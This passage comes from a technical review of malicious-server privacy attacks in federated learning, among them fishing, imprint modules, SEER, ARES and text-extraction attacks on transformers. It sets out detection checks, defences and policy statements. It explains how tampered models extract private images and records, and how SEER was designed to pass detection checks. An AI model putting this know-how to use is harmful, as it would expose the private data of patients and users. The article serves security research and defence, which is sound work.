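A small group of hospitals that take part in every round is an easier target, because the server can narrow its search from one round to the next. It sets the cutoff at the average feature value of the target class, so the next update covers only the images below that average. It then moves the cutoff to the average of those images and repeats the process. Each round removes about half of the remaining images, so narrowing 256 images to one should take about log₂ 256 = 8 rounds. In tests on users whose photographs all had the same label, the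 search took about eight rounds on average. It relies on the hospital computing its updates on the same images each time.

### From a gradient to a picture

After isolating an image's gradient, an attacker must still reconstruct the image from it. In the 39% test, Wen and colleagues counted a success when the gradient they obtained had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the true gradient of a single image. The test did not measure the quality of the picture an attacker could reconstruct.

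To reconstruct the images, the researchers passed the isolated gradients to Geiping's 2020 optimiser. With batches of 32 photographs, the best reconstruction per batch scored 17.4 dB, compared with 14.0 dB for the 2020 attack on its own. This reduces the typical pixel error from about 20% of the full range to 13%. With batches of 50, the scores were 17.6 and 14.6 dB. These scores somewhat overstate the performance of both methods, because they cover only the best image in each batch and the researchers first aligned it with the original. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew the labels. Fishing reduces a large batch to a single image, but gradient matching still limits the quality of the reconstruction, which is far from the near-perfect copies produced by the imprint module.

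A better inversion method gives better pictures. APRIL, which Jiahao Lu and co-workers published in 2021, calculates the input of a vision transformer directly from its gradient, but mixes images together if there is more than one. Wen and colleagues combined it with fishing for a single class and measured the best image per batch:

| Batch size | APRIL alone | APRIL with fishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 dB | 23.2 dB |
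| 2 | 12.7 dB | 21.0 dB |
| 64 | 8.3 dB | 21.2 dB |
| 256 | 8.4 dB | 21.5 dB |

With fishing, the batch size hardly matters. However, to recreate the conditions APRIL needs, the researchers altered the transformer's first block, removing the layer normalisation and the residual connection, a shortcut that carries the input past a layer. Software that accepts only a vetted architecture would reject such a model. The result shows that fishing can extend a single-image attack to large batches, but not that an ordinary vision transformer leaks pictures of this quality.

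### Outliers are exposed first

Fishing exposes unusual images before typical ones, because the image with the lowest value of the chosen feature is the first to be alone below the cutoff. Wen and colleagues estimate that, in a group of n images, the search finds the lowest one in about log n rounds but needs on the order of n log n for the one in the middle. They warn that the outliers could belong to under-represented groups. A hospital patient with a rare condition might be an example, although the experiments measured only how quickly outliers emerge and did not examine groups of people. An average success rate can therefore hide a much higher risk for some users, and adding more typical images to the batch gives an outlier little protection.

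### Choosing which text to extract

Decepticons is designed to recover all of the text, and its accuracy falls as the number of tokens grows. Chu, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning*, instead target sequences that contain a chosen phrase, such as "my credit card number is". They alter the parameters so that the transformer picks out the relevant sequences and encodes them in the gradient. They report that this works even under extremely large-scale aggregation, where attacks designed to extract all of the text recover nothing meaningful. *Geminio* (2024) later brought similar targeting to images. It uses models that link pictures and language, which let an attacker describe in words which photographs to reconstruct.

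## Detection, stronger attacks and privacy claims, 2022 to 2026

These attacks work only if users run the tampered model and send back the result. Researchers disagree about how easily users could notice the tampering, and about whether users should rely on checking the models they receive or on adding noise to the results they send back.

### Inspection or noise

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues considered an obvious way for a user's software to detect the imprint module, which is to compute the rank of its weight matrix. The rank is one because all the rows are the same. They expected attackers to disguise this pattern with little effort, and doubted that a defender could win by analysing the model. In *Decepticons*, Fowl and colleagues added that a user who looks for known attacks will always lag behind attackers, and that a transformer offers too many ways to hide an attack for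 any list of suspicious patterns to cover.

They preferred local differential privacy, which limits what an update reveals whatever parameters the server has chosen. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, and they cited earlier research showing that accuracy falls most for under-represented groups. If those groups supply many of the outliers that Fishing exposes first, the people who most need the protection would also see the largest drop in accuracy.

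A little noise does not stop the attack in *Robbing the Fed*. The attack divides one part of the gradient by another, so a small error in the divisor can change the brightness of the whole image, but the image is still recognisable. Fowl and colleagues added Laplace noise, a standard choice in differential privacy, and could still see private images at a noise level of 0.01. They did not give a corresponding ε, so the test does not show at what level of formal privacy the attack still works.

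### Checking whether one example dominates

Garov and co-workers in Sofia and Zurich made the first thorough study of what users could detect. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, proposed a measure that uses something the server never sees, the separate gradient of each example in a user's batch. For every linear or convolutional layer, the user measures the size of each example's gradient and computes

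largest / (sum of all sizes − largest)

The disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR, is the highest value across the layers. If 50 examples have gradients of equal size, the ratio is 1/49, or about 0.02. If one example has a gradient and the other 49 have none, the ratio is infinite, as it is for fishing, which aims for this situation.

Garov and colleagues then gradually weakened Fishing to see whether a milder version could avoid detection. The attack succeeded only when the D-SNR was unusually high. A model that nobody has tampered with can also have a high D-SNR, for instance when it has overfitted its training data. They consider the alarm correct in that case too, because the model still exposes one example.

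D-SNR misses the imprint module because the module records many images at once, so no single one dominates. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, confirmed this with a 128-row module in a ResNet-18, where the D-SNR of every monitored layer stayed close to zero. For attacks of this type, Garov and colleagues rely on inspecting the weights. An added layer at the front is obvious. Without one, the server has to make the convolutions pass the image through unchanged, which means altering about 98% of a ResNet-18's weights. The researchers divided the largest entry of each first-layer filter by the sum of the others and found values below 0.3 in all 12 networks they measured. A pass-through filter has only one nonzero entry, so its ratio is infinite.

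They conclude that users can detect all earlier malicious-server attacks, but their experiments covered only image classifiers and did not include Decepticons. Checking for pass-through filters also does not help detect attacks on a tabular-data model that already starts with a linear layer.

### SEER

The same researchers built SEER, an attack that shows neither sign. In the earlier attacks, everything the server needs is visible in the gradient, so the user can find it too. SEER adds a secret decoder, which the server trains together with the model on its own images before sending the model to users.

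The decoder's first part is a linear map, d, that compresses the gradient. Training adjusts the model and the map together so that d sends the gradient of every image close to zero, except for one image with a chosen property, such as the brightest in the batch. Since d is linear, it can be applied to the sum:

d(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) = d(g₁) + d(g₂) + … + d(gₙ) ≈ d(gradient of the brightest image)

The second part turns the result into an image. The user sees gradients of ordinary size because the images separate only after the server applies its secret map.

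With batches of 512 small images, SEER recovered an image from 87.8% of batches, counting any reconstruction above 19 dB as a success. With batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, it succeeded in 82.1% of batches, averaging 21.9 dB. SEER recovers an approximate copy of only one image per batch, far fewer than the imprint module recovers. The next table compares the attacks on 100 batches of 128 small images. A larger β makes Fishing stronger.

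| Attack | Good reconstruction | Good and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing, β = 400 | 77% | 4% |
| Fishing, β = 100 | 63% | 8% |
| Fishing, β = 12.5 | 8% | 1% |
| LOKI | 100% | 0% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

"Undetected" here means that SEER passed the two checks by Garov and colleagues, who designed the attack with those checks in mind. A different check might detect it.

SEER takes days to train but needs little data. Training took up to seven days on one data-centre graphics processor for small images and 14 days for ImageNet. With only 2,500 training images, the attack still succeeded on 80.6% of batches. A version trained on photographs of everyday objects and animals recovered images from 98% of batches of skin-lesion photographs. The server needs to know the approximate batch size. A model trained for batches of 128 succeeded on 67.5% of batches of 256 and 42% of batches of 64.

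Secure aggregation over four or eight users lowered the success rate to between 41% and 61%. That is still a serious leak, but a typical training round on phones involves far more users.

With gradients clipped to a size of 3, SEER succeeded on 84% of batches at a relative noise level of 0.005, on 43.5% at 0.007 and on none at 0.01. Garov and colleagues still conclude that differential privacy needs too much noise to be practical. They see more promise in better detection, the opposite of the Maryland group's preference. But their noise experiment measured only the attack's success. To show whether that much noise is practical, they would also have had to measure how much accuracy the model loses at 0.01.

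### The case that the danger is overstated

Wang and Li, at the University of Toronto, argue that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical federated learning. They say an attack either leaves detectable traces or depends on conditions that real systems rarely meet.

The first objection to the attacks concerns added layers. When a user's software loads parameters into a model it has already defined, common tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow either report an error or ignore any layer that is not in that model, so an imprint module added by the server would never run. This is a good objection where the user's software fixes the architecture, but it does not apply to services that let an outside customer define the whole model, one of the settings Fowl and colleagues had in mind. It also does not apply to Decepticons and Fishing, which add no layers.

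Second, SEER depends on batch normalisation. Rescaling each image by the whole batch's statistics lets one image's gradient depend on the others, so the model can respond to the brightest image in a batch. Newer networks mostly normalise each image separately, and batch normalisation often works badly in federated learning because users' data differ. Without it, the server has to fix a brightness cutoff in advance, and Wang and Li calculate that the chance of isolating exactly one image falls to about 37%. They describe SEER as ineffective on networks without batch normalisation, but they did not test it on one, and an attack that isolates an image in more than a third of batches would still be a threat.

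Third, they argue that FedAvg weakens any attack that relies on carefully trained weights, because each local step moves the weights away from the values the server chose. They cite an experiment in which Garov and colleagues let eight users train a SEER model normally for several rounds. The attack's success rate was still 94% after two rounds, but fell to 26% after four and 6% after five. In practice a server could send fresh malicious weights every round, so only the drift between download and upload matters. A single step at five times the learning rate left the success rate at 91%, which suggests that several steps weaken the attack more than one large step does.

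*Decepticons* contains a reply to this argument. Fowl and colleagues point out that the server usually sets the users' learning rate, η, as well. After T local steps, a user's parameters have changed by

−η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

If the learning rate η is tiny, the weights barely move between steps, so every gradient is almost the same as at the server's original weights. Dividing the change in weights by −η then gives nearly the same sum as FedSGD. This fails if the user's software doesn't allow unusually small learning rates, or if the changes are so small that they are lost to rounding. SEER would probably still be somewhat less effective, because batch normalisation treats each local batch separately, much as it does with several users under secure aggregation. Neither side tested SEER under FedAvg.

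#### The warm-up check

Wang and Li's last point is that users can run a quick test before they train. The user takes five training steps on 128 of their own examples and tracks the mean, spread and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target. For batch normalisation layers, the check tracks the outputs instead. It then computes how far each value departs from its recent history:

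z = (current value − past mean) / past standard deviation

If any z exceeds a threshold, the user skips that round. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, but would take longer on a phone.

The reported detection results cover one attack, Fishing, on one type of network. Under the attack, the last layer's biases gave a z of about 97.5 billion, while the largest value in an honest ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000 throughout training. The separation is clear, but D-SNR already detects Fishing, rising from 0.03 to infinity in the same test. Wang and Li give no detection results for SEER, the attack that most needs a new check. They also followed only one honest model and report no false alarm rate. In a system with a million users, even one false alarm per thousand users would turn away a thousand people each time everyone took part.

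Many of these experiments share code from the Maryland group. Geiping's open-source library, "breaching", collects attacks on federated learning, including the imprint module and Fishing. Garov and colleagues used its version of Fishing, Wang and Li built their evaluation partly on it, and comparisons for ARES, a 2026 attack, also used its code. Sharing a library makes it less likely that a rival attack looks weak because someone reimplemented it badly, but experiments can also inherit the library's default settings. When Garov and colleagues measured the D-SNR of Fishing, they kept the default of batches in which every image belongs to the same class.

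### New attacks on unchanged architectures

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the imprint idea to linear layers already in a network. In an image network, such a layer usually comes after the convolutions, so separating its inputs gives the server each image's activations, the numbers that the earlier layers computed from it. The new part of the attack reconstructs each image from its activations.

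The difficulty is that ReLU has set many of the activations to zero. ARES fills the gap with a fact that image compression also uses: a photograph can be written as a combination of standard wave patterns, most of which contribute almost nothing. Write the image as x = Ψα, where Ψ holds the patterns and α says how much of each to use. The server gives the first layer random weights W and treats the ReLU as a scaling by μ plus some noise, so the activations h are roughly μ(WΨα + b). It then looks for the α that minimises

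‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μWΨα − μb‖₂

The first term favours combinations of few patterns, and the second requires them to fit the activations. The next table gives the average PSNR, in decibels, of the reconstructions on a small convolutional network.

| Data | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.3 | 90.5 | 37.1 |
| ImageNet | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |
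| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 120.9 | 70.0 | 37.7 |

The imprint module scored between 14.9 and 17.4 dB on the same data. However, Gong and colleagues had moved it to the built-in layer, where the preceding ReLUs destroy about half the signal, so these scores are not a comparison with the original attack. Average PSNR also gives disproportionate weight to near-perfect copies, as in *Robbing the Fed*.

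The network made the task much easier than an ordinary image classifier would. It has two convolutional layers, neither of which shrinks the picture, and the first turns the three colour values of each pixel into 12 numbers. Even if ReLU removes half of them, the server has more measurements than unknowns. A ResNet-18, by contrast, reduces a photograph of 150,528 colour values to 512 numbers before its final linear layer. Garov and colleagues had named this shrinking as a main obstacle to such attacks, and ARES has yet to overcome it. Gong and colleagues did not test whether users could detect the attack. The attack sets every convolutional layer after the first to pass its input through, so the filter check should detect it if users check all layers.

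ARES still produced pictures at about 20 dB under differential privacy with ε = 10. But this guarantee is very weak, because the probability of a given message can differ between two inputs by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Gong and colleagues say that stronger noise sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

They also report 53.7 and 51.9 dB under secure aggregation with ten users and 320 or 640 images in total, using LOKI's method of sending each user different parameters. Users could block this by confirming that they all received the same model. The method also needs separate filters for each user. At three filters per user, as in the paper's example, the 64 filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 would be enough for 21 users.

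#### Knowing that a record is real

An attacker can usually see whether a reconstructed photograph is right, but checking reconstructed tables of numbers is much harder. Suppose one person is 30 and earns £20,000, and another is 50 and earns £60,000. If both fall in the same band, the server may recover a plausible record of a 40-year-old earning £40,000 that matches neither person.

In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this with an algebraic test that certifies when a band contains exactly one record. The server then stops dividing that band and uses its remaining rows to split the others over several rounds. In a two-dimensional illustration, this takes four rounds, compared with six for an earlier method that keeps dividing every occupied band down to a fixed width. Diana and colleagues report exact recovery of records from large batches, including the value the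 model was meant to predict. The server needs to know only the range of each feature and does not change the architecture.

The attack assumes that users compute one gradient over their full dataset in each round and do not check the parameters. The first assumption could fit a bank or hospital better than a phone. But such an institution could also have the resources to inspect the model, and a rank check is meant to detect repeated rows like those that define the bands.

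#### Progress without tampering

Attacks by honest-but-curious servers have also improved, and inspecting the model cannot reveal them. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, the 2025 method FedLeak reached 19.0 dB on batches of 64 ImageNet pictures but recovered nothing recognisable from batches of 256.

Other methods exploit the fact that a linear layer's gradient is a sum of rank-one terms, one per example, so its rank is at most B for a batch of B examples. If B is smaller than the number of values in each input, the gradient restricts the inputs to a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the zeros produced by ReLU help to locate them exactly. B is usually small enough for images and text, but rarely for tables, which have few columns. Diana and colleagues write that such attacks now recover exact inputs from batches of up to 200. This contradicts the 2021 advice that batches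 of 32 or more are reasonably safe, at least for networks with suitable linear layers.

### What organisations can promise

A 2021 version of *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, which Fowl and colleagues quote in *Robbing the Fed*, still included the early claim that an update usually contains much less information than the data behind it. That claim applies to models that the server has not tampered with. A ResNet-18 gradient consists of about 11.7 million numbers, enough to hold 77 full-sized photographs, and a malicious server can control what information it contains.

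By January 2024, official statements about privacy in federated learning had become more careful. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) in a series of posts produced with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The post warns that "federated learning alone is not a complete solution" for privacy during training and recommends two kinds of protection. "Input privacy" uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the organisation that combines them. "Output privacy", mainly differential privacy, limits what the finished model reveals about its training data.

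That advice does not cover a malicious server, a case the post does not discuss. Secure aggregation provides input privacy in CDEI's sense, yet the imprint module recovers images from the summed updates. Differential privacy does not protect against a malicious server either, unless users add the noise themselves, as they do in the on-device system from 2021. Remote attestation, which lets a device verify what code a server is running, could also help, but only if the verified code controls which parameters the server sends.

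The researchers ran the attacks described here on public datasets, and Gong and colleagues state that they had no access to deployed systems or personal data. The results are evidence of what a server could extract, but they don't show whether any operator has done this. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that no attacks had happened, because an operator may use a malicious model for only one round.
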